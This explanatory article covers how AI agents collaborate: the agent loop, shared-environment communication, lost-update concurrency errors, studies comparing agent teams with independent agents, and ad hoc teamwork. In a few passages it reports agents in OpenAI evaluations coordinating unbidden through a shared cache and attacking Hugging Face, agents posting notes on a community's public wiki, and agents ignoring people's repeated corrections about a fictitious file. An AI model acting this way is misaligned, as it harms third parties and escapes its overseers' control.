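# How AI agents work together when they can act on the world, how they adapt to one another, and how people can oversee them

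## What does it mean for AI systems to collaborate in the world?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools that change something outside the conversation. It may edit files, run programs, send email or place orders. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and sets its task and permissions. Agents collaborate when they adapt their actions to one another in a shared environment that each can observe and change, such as files, accounts, markets or a physical space.

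Early in 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare. That changed within about a year. In March 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found that most of the well-known coding agents could start helper agents. By default, OpenAI's coding agent Codex can run several specialised agents in parallel and gather their results, according to its *Subagents* documentation as of May 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, describes a far larger group of about 10,000 agents, running at once, that produced a proof about the equations of fluid motion. The agents assigned to that problem sent one another 2.7 million messages, and the proof came about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them.

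### The agent loop

All of these systems run the same short cycle, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex. A program around the model, often called the harness, assembles a text containing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the folder the agent is working in, and the user's request. This text is the model's context, and it is the only information the model has apart from what it learned in training. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the end of the context, and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times for one user request, until the model responds without requesting a tool call.

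An agent's tool calls can change its environment, so its closing message may be the least important thing it produces. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it leaves on the user's machine.

The loop also has a weakness that appears only when other agents are present. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a value an agent has read stays the same in its context even if the value changes outside it. If an agent reads a price and another agent changes it a minute later, the first agent will keep reasoning from the old price until it reads the price again or is notified of the change.

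### How a second agent enters the loop

One agent can affect another only by getting something into its context, for example by sending it a direct message. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a feature, experimental and off by default as of October 2026, in which one session of the coding agent Claude Code acts as lead. The lead, or orchestrator, splits up the task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. Each agent has a mailbox, and the software adds incoming messages to the agent's context with a note that they come from another agent, not the user.

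The other way is indirect. An agent changes something in the shared environment as it works, and another agent comes across the change. Biologists named this stigmergy when studying how termites build nests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues as the usual places where it happens among language-model agents.

Direct and indirect communication can overlap. A Claude Code mailbox is a file on disk that other agents' messages change. For that reason, *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper on agents that work at the same time, classes mailboxes as part of the environment. The practical difference is that a message has a sender and an addressee, which a trace in a shared file may lack, so software can log the message and screen it before delivery.

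*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can use such traces without being told about one another. The team gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store for saving intermediate results. The prompt described the store as a convenience for the agent's own work and did not mention other agents. Two of the four held halves of one problem. In one run, an agent had to find the digit sum of 659838 and multiply it by a number it did not have. Another agent had the digit sum of 861298 and needed the first agent's result. Each saved its own half (39 and 34) under the name its task used, listed the store again, saw a name it had not written, read the value and submitted the product, 1326. The agents depended on the shared store to exchange these results. When the team gave each agent a private store with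 an identical interface, the number of runs in which both succeeded fell from 49 of 50 to none, and from 47 of 50 to none in a second version that another researcher had built independently. The team counted only reads and correct answers, and the experiment does not show that either agent meant to tell another anything.

### Who runs the agents, and who meant them to meet

The same two channels occur in three different settings. In a team set up by one operator, all the agents serve one task, and the operator can inspect and stop any of them. The agents' goals are compatible by design, so the usual problem is miscoordination, such as when one agent misreads a handover or two agents do work that does not fit together.

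Agents with different owners interact when, for example, one firm's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's agent. Consumers are starting to use agents this way too. In his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes how his personal agent noticed that an airline credit was about to expire and, when he asked, contacted the airline for an extension. He expects such agents to overwhelm company help desks soon. Agents can conflict even when each does just what its owner wants because, as Hammond and colleagues argue, aligning each agent with its owner does not resolve differences between the owners' interests. Normally, neither owner sees the other agent's transcript, which is the record of its inputs, reasoning and tool calls.

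The remaining setting is unusual because the agents find each other even though their operator meant to keep them apart. In July 2026, for example, agents in OpenAI's evaluations met through a shared software cache, and hundreds of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody assigns roles or writes rules for such a group because nobody planned for it.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study by the Gradient Institute, divides systems slightly differently, by who governs them: a single organisation, several organisations under shared rules, or nobody. The July agents would presumably belong in the first category, where control is easiest. The study recognises that agents with independent tasks may interact incidentally. But an operator's power to inspect every agent is much less useful if the operator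 doesn't know there is a group to inspect.

### What acting adds to talking

A person can discard a conversation in which two chatbots confuse each other, but actions are harder to undo. Lyu and colleagues note that a command to a live computer system has no effect until it runs, so an agent cannot see the result while the command is still a draft. An agent can reverse some commands, for example by restoring the previous configuration, but it cannot take back an email that someone has already read.

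Agents' actions also overlap in time. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) constructs a simple example. A flight-booking agent reads a travel date of 14 June from a shared record and spends several seconds composing the reservation. Meanwhile, the traveller uses another agent to move the trip to 21 June. The first agent then books the flight for the 14th, even though no component has malfunctioned. Yang and colleagues explain that language-model agents are especially prone to this because the model takes seconds or minutes to produce its next step, while the tool call takes milliseconds. This leaves a lot of time for the world to change between when an agent reads information and when it acts on it.

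Collaboration between agents can also affect people who never agreed to take part. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) reconstructs how agents in an OpenAI evaluation spent over five weeks leaving notes for one another on a public wiki belonging to a community of German-speaking software developers.

The wiki also shows how an environment can carry messages its owner never intended. An environment can carry false messages too. The Australian study recounts an experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. Other agents found the file and concluded that a real list had recently become corrupted. The whole group then set about recovering it, although people repeatedly told them the list had never existed.

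### A stock count that goes wrong

Agents can cause problems when their actions overlap. Suppose two sales agents work for a shop with 10 items in stock. Each reads the count, makes a sale, subtracts the number sold and writes the new total.

| Step | Action | Count on record | Items on the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A reads the count | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Agent B reads the count | 10 | 10 |
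| 3 | Agent A sells 3 and writes 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | Agent B sells 4 and writes 6 | 6 | 3 |

Both agents subtracted correctly, but B's total overwrote A's, so the record is too high by 3, the size of A's sale. An agent that now receives an order for 5 items will accept it, and the shop won't be able to deliver. If B had written first and A second, the record would show 7 and be too high by 4. Database engineers call this kind of error a lost update, and it happens in real agent software. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* reproduces one from an open bug report on deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance.

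A lock, which is a marker that only one agent can hold at a time, prevents this. Agent A takes the lock, reads 10, sells 3, writes 7 and releases it. Agent B has to wait, then reads 7, sells 4 and writes 3. The lock must cover the reading as well as the writing, because if B read the count of 10 before waiting, it would still write 6.

With a single writer, the agents instead send "take 3" and "take 4" to the only program that can change the count. It applies requests one at a time, so the count goes from 10 to 7 to 3, or from 10 to 6 to 3. The program can also refuse an order larger than the stock. Anthropic's agent teams use both methods. A file lock stops two agents from claiming the same task, and the documentation advises giving each agent its own files, since two agents that edit the same file will overwrite each other's work.

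Agents can also skip the lock and check at the moment of writing. B's total then goes through only if the count is still 10, and otherwise B starts again. For a stock count, any of these methods takes little time, because the agent can do its thinking beforehand and hold any lock only while it reads and writes. Conflicts are harder to handle in long tasks. Lyu and colleagues ran ten workloads in which agents competed for the same resources. When agents held locks for a whole task, the group was only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after another, and agents often got stuck waiting for each other's locks. Checking at the end and redoing the work was slower than taking turns and used 1.83 times as much text processing. With no control, the agents were fast but got 13% of trials right. The team had picked workloads full of conflicts, so the results are better evidence of how much harm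 a conflict does than of how often one arises.

Allowing only one agent to write to each object does not prevent every conflict, because an agent can still act on information it read before another agent changed it. Lyu and colleagues measured a case on a live cluster, a set of machines that runs online services. A faulty release had left three services on a bad software version. Agent A listed the services and began repairing those three. Agent B was assigned to make a trial copy of one of them, and it read that service's version before A had repaired it. A changed only existing services and B only created a new one, so they never wrote to the same object. Both reported success, but the cluster was left with a trial copy of the bad version, due to receive live traffic at the next release. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up on the good version.

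### Adapting during a task and adapting through training

When agent B waits for the lock and reads 7 instead of 10, it acts differently because its context is different. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what it produces from a given context, stay the same. This adaptation within a task is quick but easily lost, because a context holds a limited amount of text. Bolin describes how Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when the context nears its limit. Agents can keep information longer by saving it to a memory, such as a file that later sessions read. If other agents can read that file too, the memory is also a channel between agents.

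Adaptation through training changes a model's weights. The experiment with the shared store shows the influence of both the prompt and the model. When Abrahamsson and colleagues deleted "check your workspace again before submitting" from GPT-6 Astra's prompt, leaving the weights unchanged, the number of runs in which an agent read another's entry dropped from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. They also gave identical prompts to different models. In the independent rebuild, agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 read one another's entries in 50 of 50 runs, and agents running Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 4 of 50. That gap must come mostly from the models, though the experiment cannot show which part of their training produced it.

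Developers now also deliberately train models to collaborate. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to reach objectives together. Its source, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, said that earlier models had learned to reason alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their work. He said collaboration was very difficult to train and gave few details of the method.

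An operator can remove whatever an agent picked up during a task by starting a fresh session and clearing the memory. But a habit that comes from training is present in every copy of the model, including copies whose operators never wanted them to work with anyone.

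## When does a team of agents do better than one?

Ten agents will usually do better than one, if only because they do ten times the work. A fairer comparison is between different ways of using the same amount of computation. An operator could run one agent for a very long time, or start many agents that never communicate and keep the best result, which researchers call best-of-N. The operator could also put all the agents in one large team that shares findings as it goes, or split them into many small teams that work separately and keep the best team's result.

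### Four ways to spend the same computation

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried all four in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They chose 12 long tasks, such as locating a source of groundwater pollution, writing fast code for graphics chips and filling the gaps in a formal mathematical proof. Each task had a verifier, a program that scores an attempt without human help. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model with 27 billion weights, and had 12 hours for nearly every task. Team members worked on separate copies of the task and shared only a forum, where they could post results and read one another's notes. They had no manager and no assigned roles.

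With a budget of 100 agents, ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. A single group of 100 ran on only four tasks and lost to ten teams of ten on all four, by 8% to 30%.

Giving one agent more time helped very little on the one task where Wang and colleagues measured this, training a program that labels items in a network. A single agent scored 52.0 on average after six hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents working for six hours each, the same total time, scored about 57. With only two agents, it made no difference whether they communicated, so the gain came from having a second attempt.

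The table gives scores for five of the tasks. Higher is better, but each task has its own scale.

| Task | One agent (average) | Best of 10 agents | One team of 10 (average) | Best of 100 agents | Best of ten teams of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label items in a network | 52.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Complete a formal proof | 3.5 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Locate a pollution source | 49.1 | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
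| Place adverts on a grid | 62.0 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Speed up one step of a language model | 0.72 | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

With a budget of 100 agents, small teams scored 27% higher on average across the 12 tasks, but about 12% higher when the proof task is excluded. The advert-placement task left little room for improvement, because ten independent agents already came close to the best score any method reached. On the language-model task, almost every attempt failed and scored zero, so the agents had little to share.

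The case for teams is also weaker when fewer agents are available. When Wang and colleagues limited each approach to ten agents, the team beat the best of the independent agents on 8 of the 12 tasks. The case is weaker for stronger models too, because a team can add little when the model already does well on a task. When they repeated the comparison on eight tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams were clearly ahead on three.

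The evidence for the poor result from the team of 100 is limited, with two runs per task except for a graphics-chip task, which had only one. The forum may also explain some of the drop, because it showed the largest teams only the newest 100 titles and any unread posts, while small teams could see the whole list. Ten was not always the best size either. On the network task, two teams of 50 both scored a perfect 100.

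### Why small teams can win

Wang and colleagues explain their results with some simple statistics. Suppose that attempts at a task have an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the scores spread around the average. If the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected best of N independent attempts is

μ + σ × a(N),

where a(N) depends only on the number of attempts. It is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. Going from ten attempts to 100 therefore adds only about one standard deviation to the expected best score, while anything that raises the average counts in full.

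Here is an invented example with 100 agents to spend.

| Plan | Attempts | Average | Standard deviation | Expected best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent agents | 100 | 50 | 10 | 50 + 2.51 × 10 ≈ 75 |
| Ten teams of ten | 10 | 65 | 8 | 65 + 1.54 × 8 ≈ 77 |
| One team of 100 | 1 | 70 | any | 70 |

The large team has the highest average but the lowest expected best result, because the operator has only one result to choose from. The independent agents produce the most results, but their average is too low for them to rank first. This order could easily change, since if the small teams' standard deviation were 5 instead of 8, their expected best would be about 73 and the independent agents would rank first.

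When teams and single agents have the same standard deviation and the budget is 100 agents, a team of ten is worth using only if it averages about one standard deviation more than a single agent. The required advantage is 1.3 standard deviations at a budget of 20 and 0.73 at a budget of 1,000, so small teams become more worthwhile as the budget grows.

On the network task, the formula predicts a score of about 82 for the best of 100 agents and 92 for the best of ten teams, close to the measured 81.5 and 95.1. It predicted the right winner on nine of the 12 tasks. It is least accurate when the scores don't follow a bell curve. On one of the graphics-chip tasks, the independent agents' scores piled up just below a ceiling, but the formula assumes that a few of 100 agents would score above it, so it predicted that teams would gain only 1% when they actually gained 40%.

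Keeping teams apart also preserves a variety of approaches. Agents on the forum copied good solutions quickly. In one group of nine working on the pollution task, six of the eight teammates resubmitted a new best solution within ten minutes after it appeared, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. Copying helps a small team, but Wang and colleagues think it makes a large one settle on a single approach too early. With ten separate teams, one can settle on a poor approach without affecting the other nine.

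The same reasoning applies to the choice of model. A team of ten agents running Qwen, a small model, costs about as much as one or two agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol scores well, but its results vary little from run to run, so running it again adds little. At the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, Qwen teams did better on four of eight tasks. Wang and colleagues priced Qwen by the hours it occupied their chips. Pricing it by the text it processed raises the count to six.

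All of this needs a verifier. Without one, an operator with ten finished results would still have to work out which is best.

### What agents gain by communicating

If a team of ten agents beats the best of ten independent agents, communication must be helping. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, examines this more closely. The researchers gave identical agents the same goal and a shared folder with a log, a list of adopted approaches and a record of scores. The prompt asked each agent to start with a different approach and to adopt another agent's only after seeing a clearly better result.

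Their first test used ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games that come without instructions, so an agent must work out the rules, the goal and the controls by playing. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because the games are easy for newer models, and Park and colleagues wanted a model that still had room to improve. Teams of three completed 4.6% of games, against 1.4% for the best of three independent agents. Teams of five completed 8.0%, against 2.2% for the best of five. It took 13 independent agents to match the teams of three and 33 to match the teams of five.

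These multiples come from very few games. The teams of five completed a game in 40 of 500 trials, and two of the 25 games accounted for 33 of those completions. One of the two, LP85, is still the best evidence that a team can do something its members cannot. A single agent never completed it in 64 trials, while teams of five completed it in 13 of 20. Giving one agent five times as many moves did not help much, since it cleared each of the game's levels in at most 10% of trials.

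The teams also produced nearly twice as much text as the same number of independent agents, so comparing them by number of agents understates the computation they used. But this extra computation does not explain the result, because enough independent agents to match a team's success rate would have produced 3.8 to 4.9 times as much text as the team did.

Communication improved the average agent's play, not just the best agent's. Park and colleagues scored how efficiently each agent played compared with people trying the games for the first time. The average member of a team of five scored 8.9%, about the same as the best of five independent agents and more than twice the average independent agent's 3.8%.

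Their second test was a packing puzzle in which agents write a program that fits irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. The best of 60 independent three-hour runs scored 0.883. Twenty runs by teams of three used the same total agent-hours, and the best scored 0.945, beating the previous record of 0.894. Wang and colleagues also compared many small teams with many independent agents, and the small teams did better there too.

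According to the log of the record run, one agent came up with an idea and another made it practical. The first agent saw that its method left gaps that later pieces could not fill. It proposed placing each piece where it touches as many occupied squares as possible, but its own program was slow and the score barely moved for half an hour. The second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message, without reading its code, and made the search fast enough to test every rotation and reflection of a piece within the two-second limit. This took the score past 0.90. A third agent changed the rule to count contact with the walls of the box as well. Independent agents also tried counting contacts, but the best of them did not reach the same quality in three hours.

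In the third test, agents had to build the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. After 96 hours, a team of four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had a program of 1,957 bytes. The best of four independent agents reached 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution is 2,461 bytes. One agent on the team had a design that had fallen behind the team's best, at 1,993 bytes against 1,970. It combined part of that design with a teammate's, which led to the final result. An operator who kept only the best of several independent runs would have discarded the weaker design.

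Communication puts agents at a disadvantage at first because they need time to find something worth sharing. The independent agents led for about the first hour of the digit task, and they led on the grid games while computation was scarce. When Park and colleagues made five agents share the moves normally given to one, the team did worse than a single agent on both games tested.

Agents on a team also need a way to tell whether a shared result is good. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computer tasks where agents may have no reliable way to rank unfinished solutions, a team of two did better than one attempt but no better than two independent attempts. Park and colleagues think this difficulty may explain why debate between models often showed no benefit in earlier experiments. An agent that cannot check an answer may abandon a good one because most other agents disagree.

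Teams can also do better by searching more widely. Park and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic in which coordinating agents found more software vulnerabilities than independent agents did, but also searched a wider area and used more computation. Where both groups searched, they used about the same amount of computation per vulnerability. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues, compares ways of organising agents across many kinds of task. Wang and colleagues summarise its results as ranging from large gains to large losses, depending on the task. Park and colleagues read it as showing that teams clearly help when a task splits cleanly into parts.

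### What speed costs

Even when a team reaches no better result than one agent would, it may get there sooner. Economists use a number, λ, to describe how well work divides among workers. In the simplest version, N workers finish a job N^λ times as fast as one, so a hundred workers are a hundred times as fast if λ is 1 and no faster than one if λ is 0. They call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter because it is lower when people get in each other's way.

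If λ is 0.6 and one agent needs 100 hours for a job, a hundred agents would finish it in a little over six hours, about 16 times as fast. They would use about 630 agent-hours, or about six times as many as the single agent. If λ were 0.5, they would be 10 times as fast and use 10 times the agent-hours. If it were 0.7, they would be about 25 times as fast and use about 4 times the agent-hours.

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, according to Understanding AI. He notes that this is in line with economists' estimates for human teams. Whether such a team is worthwhile depends on how urgent the job is. A firm whose website has failed might pay six times as much to fix it in a sixteenth of the time, but doing the same for a report due next month would be wasteful.

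Results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, fit this picture. According to Understanding AI, going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement, and adding more helped much less. After two hours, groups of 100 were far ahead of groups of 10 and 30. The smaller groups caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents mostly made the work faster.

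That is hard to reconcile with LP85, the game that teams often completed and single agents never did. λ measures how much sooner a team finishes a task than one agent would, so it has no meaning for a task that one agent never completes. Understanding AI treats it as an open question whether Park and colleagues' result extends beyond a few examples. The two findings may also concern different group sizes, since Park and colleagues tested teams of up to five and the system card reports the largest gain below ten agents.

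Forecasts of AI research done by AI depend heavily on λ. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that forecasters have assumed too high a value. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, so λ is 1. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assumes that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, a λ of about 1.4. With λ at 0.6, doubling the number of agents would make the work only about 1.5 times as fast, and a thousand times as many agents would make it about 63 times as fast.

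These numbers measure slightly different things, because effective labour can grow through better researchers as well as more of them. Naam goes further than Ord, in that he thinks adding agents helps even less with solving harder problems than with working faster, and that the gains may level off completely. He also admits that there is little experimental evidence.

The value of λ could also change. The research organisation Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the ability to divide, coordinate and combine work as a technology. Research is limited by either that ability or the supply of researchers, whichever is scarcer. Better software for agent teams would raise the limit, and training models to work together might too. Understanding AI adds that λ for AI research could be higher than Ord's estimate, because AI research is the kind of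 long, checkable work on which Park and colleagues' teams did best.

### The Navier–Stokes case

The most famous example of a large team is the 88-hour run in which about 10,000 OpenAI agents produced their Navier–Stokes proof. A correct proof would show that the system as a whole was very capable, but it would not show how much the number of agents contributed, because there is no similar run with a different number of agents to compare it with.

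Noam Brown of OpenAI gives most of the credit to the unreleased model the agents ran on. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said in an interview that Understanding AI quotes. He also said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tried a smaller group because such runs are expensive.

Brown's view deserves some weight because he works on multi-agent reasoning and might be expected to overstate its importance. But his figure is a judgement, not a measurement, and crediting the model also benefits OpenAI, which sells models. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to test the same model on the same problem in at least three other setups: one agent with a very long time, many independent agents, and a smaller team.

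If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, and if Ord's range for λ held for this model and for so large a group, a single agent would need between one and six years to do the same work. Understanding AI similarly interprets Brown's remark to mean that one copy of the model would probably have found the proof eventually, and that the team only found it sooner. If so, using a team made little difference to the mathematics but was almost the whole reason the result was ready in September. But nobody knows whether a single agent would ever have found the proof.

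### How designed teams fail

The simplest way for a team to fail is to do the same work twice. Wang and colleagues measured this on the pollution task, where an answer consists of nine numbers and each agent may submit only once every two minutes. Agents began to announce which combination they would try next so that nobody else would waste a turn on it. In the two runs where announcements could be matched to submissions, 43% of the announcements worked as intended, meaning that the agent named an untried combination and submitted it within two minutes. A third of the announcements named a combination that a teammate had tried minutes earlier.

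Agents can also lose time trying to avoid duplicate work. In one group of five, an agent took charge of dividing up the search. After a teammate submitted the same combination as this agent had, the agent told the teammate to hold off, and the teammate spent about 50 minutes mostly waiting. The group finished fourth out of ten groups of its size. Park and colleagues had their software handle part of the problem. Agents claimed numbered places in the shared folder, and the software let only one agent have each number. An agent then had to declare an approach that differed from those already claimed.

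Information can also get lost between agents. Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with an orchestrator, or manager, and did not let the workers communicate with one another. On the three tasks they report, these teams did worse than both ordinary teams and independent agents at every budget. On the pollution task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while teams without a manager averaged 76.5. Workers had to wait for instructions, and a discovery reached the others only if the manager passed it on.

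Managers may still help with other kinds of work. *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system with many supervisors and reports that it completed more tasks than single agents did in programming, planning and financial analysis. In Wang and colleagues' study, every agent could attempt the whole problem alone, so a manager had little to add. The parts of a large program or a financial model depend on one another, so someone has to make sure they fit together.

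Li and colleagues list what goes wrong with such parts. Two agents may have overlapping duties while no agent is responsible for some requirement. An agent may build on a result that no one has checked. A reviewer may find a mistake that nobody corrects, or an agent may wait for an answer that never comes. Their system attaches conditions to each piece of work. If one agent collects a company's sales figures and another uses them in a forecast, the forecast cannot start until a reviewer has accepted the figures. If the requirements change later, the acceptance lapses and the reviewer must check the figures again.

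Checking seems to be a general weakness of multi-agent systems. According to Wang and colleagues, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Mert Cemri and colleagues, 2025) found that these systems often fail because of their design and poor verification.

Agents can make conflicting edits, like those in the stock count, only when they can change the same things. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* points out that many systems avoid this problem because their agents just answer the same question several times or look up different facts. Copies of Claude Code that edit the same repository can still make conflicting changes.

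The most successful teams described above also mostly avoided this danger. Wang and colleagues gave every agent its own copy of the task, and Park and colleagues gave each agent a private folder and used locks to protect the shared result. Their findings are therefore a better guide to searching for one excellent answer than to building a large product together, because agents building a large product cannot stay out of each other's files for long.

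The software company Cursor tried the second kind of work when it had a swarm write a web browser from scratch. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, an article on the company's site, Lin calls the browser a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software". The same swarm had also struggled to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its documentation alone. Cursor later reused that task to test a redesigned swarm.

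## How do agents adjust to partners they have not met?

The agents in the most successful teams so far ran on the same model, worked towards the same goal and had a shared place to post results. An agent that meets another firm's agent has none of these advantages, and may not know which model the other agent runs on, what it can do or what it will do next.

Researchers call this problem ad hoc teamwork, which means working with partners without having trained together or agreed on a plan. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) set it as a challenge for the field in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. They expected software agents and robots to increasingly need the help of unfamiliar teammates when nobody could work out the team's strategy beforehand. In ordinary teamwork, according to slides by Stone and colleagues, people practise together, or robots receive a common language or a "locker room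 agreement" before the game. The designer of an ad hoc team player controls only that player, and other people have programmed its teammates.

A common message protocol solves only part of the problem. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) points out that no protocol can cover every situation in advance, and that nobody can force every agent's owner to adopt one.

### Working out what kind of partner it is

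In the classic approach, the agent treats its partner as one of several known types and starts with a probability for each. Each time the partner acts, the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each one by how likely that type was to act that way, then rescales them so that they add up to 1. It then chooses the action with the best expected result given those probabilities. *RECOLLAB* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) names a system called PLASTIC as the standard example.

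Most of the experiments below use Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and have to divide up the work. Suppose an agent's partner is either a plater, who usually handles plates, or a chopper, who usually handles vegetables, and that the two are equally likely. A plater's next move is towards the plates with probability 0.8, and a chopper's with probability 0.2. If the partner moves towards the plates, the probability that it is a plater becomes

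0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

If it does so again, the probability becomes

0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94.

Each move towards the plates multiplies the odds by four, and each move towards the vegetables divides them by four. A move towards the vegetables now would bring the probability back down to 0.8.

The agent also has to decide how long to watch. If it starts chopping after one observation, it picks the right job 80% of the time. Watching one more move does not improve its accuracy. If the move agrees with the first, the choice stays the same, and if it disagrees, the two types are equally likely again and the agent can only guess. Watching two more moves raises accuracy to about 90%, because the agent changes its choice if both contradict the first. Whether this is worth the wait depends on how much the team could have cooked in the meantime.

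Wallace and colleagues built an agent that watches the opening part of a game, assigns its partner to one of five types, and then plays the rest of the game with a strategy trained for that type. A language model chooses the type from a written description of the partner's behaviour, such as how long it stood at each station. In a layout called Coordination Ring, the model chose correctly only 35% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Showing it examples of past partners raised its accuracy to 96%.

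The team's score rose less than this suggests. PLASTIC identified the partner 58% of the time in that layout and scored 134 points on average, while the language model with examples scored 146. That difference is small given how much the scores varied between runs. In another layout, the language model identified more partners than PLASTIC did but scored lower, 182 points against 201.

The approach also depends on the list of types. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed types, so an agent that meets a partner whose type is not listed can become very confident in the wrong type.

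### Knowing what a partner is doing but not acting on it

An agent can identify its partner's plan correctly and still get in the way. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula et al., 2026) measures how often this happens in cooking games. The agents choose jobs that take many steps, such as washing dishes. If its partner starts washing dishes too, an agent may notice at once but still carry on.

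The table compares ProAgent, an existing language-model agent, with the one that Goel and colleagues built, in an open kitchen.

| Measure | ProAgent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the partner's job correctly | 78% | 79% |
| Chose or continued an unhelpful job despite a correct estimate | 41% | 20% |
| Switched to a helpful job within three steps of contrary evidence | 39% | 66% |
| Did the same job as the partner | 30% | 15% |

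The two agents were equally good at predicting their partners, so the difference comes from how they used their predictions. In the new agent, a small program outside the language model tracks the partner with the same kind of calculation as in the plater example. When the partner does something improbable under the current estimate, the program interrupts the agent's job and prompts the language model for a new plan. To avoid reacting to every odd movement, it does this only if the estimate was steady and confident and it has not interrupted the agent very recently.

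The agent has to check for unexpected behavior before it updates its estimate of what the partner is doing. Suppose the agent estimates with high confidence that the partner is plating, and the partner starts chopping. This is unexpected under the old estimate, but once the estimate changes to chopping, the same movements look normal and nothing would prompt the agent to change its plan.

Goel and colleagues also tested the two uses of the estimate separately. With partners who preferred plating and washing, an agent without the estimate scored 1,080 points on average in the open kitchen. Adding the estimate to the language model's prompt raised the average to 1,190, using the estimate only to interrupt the agent raised it to 1,405, and doing both raised it to 1,533. The scores varied by more than 400 points in each case, so this order is somewhat uncertain.

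Replanning much more often worked almost as well. Agents using three other rules for when to replan scored between 1,480 and 1,510 in the same setting, but they made 43 to 169 new plans per game, while the new agent made two. The new agent's saving in computation is therefore clearer than its gain in points. In most kitchens, the language-model agents also did worse than agents trained specifically for this kind of game. In one kitchen where the two cooks depended closely on each other, none of the language-model agents averaged more than 45 points. Switching from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5.2 made little difference overall.

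### When both partners adjust

All of this assumes that the partner has a plan and the agent fits in with it. Coordination is harder when the partner is also trying to fit in. For example, two agents might meet head-on in a corridor just wide enough for them to pass, both on the north side. Each expects the other to stay there, so both step to the south side and block each other again. Each then expects the other to stay on the south side, so both step back north. They can repeat this forever, even though each makes the best reply to what it last saw. More observation doesn't help, because each agent's move changes the behaviour it is trying to predict.

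The problem would be prevented by a convention, which is a way of acting that each agent follows because it expects the others to follow it, such as keeping to the right. A convention takes no time, but both agents need the same one. If one keeps to its right and the other to its left, they end up on the same side of the corridor, and they stay stuck if both keep following their own rules.

Two agents blocking each other's way can get past without any agreement if they choose their moves at random. If each tosses a coin to decide whether to step aside or stay put, then half the time exactly one of them moves and they can pass. This takes two rounds on average, and the chance that they are still stuck after five is 1 in 32. The coin tosses must be independent, however, or two copies of the same program could keep stepping aside together.

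The agents could also send a message. "I'll take the north side" is better than "I'll go left", because two agents facing each other have their left on opposite sides. But both agents need to know which way north is, and they must not send the message at the same moment.

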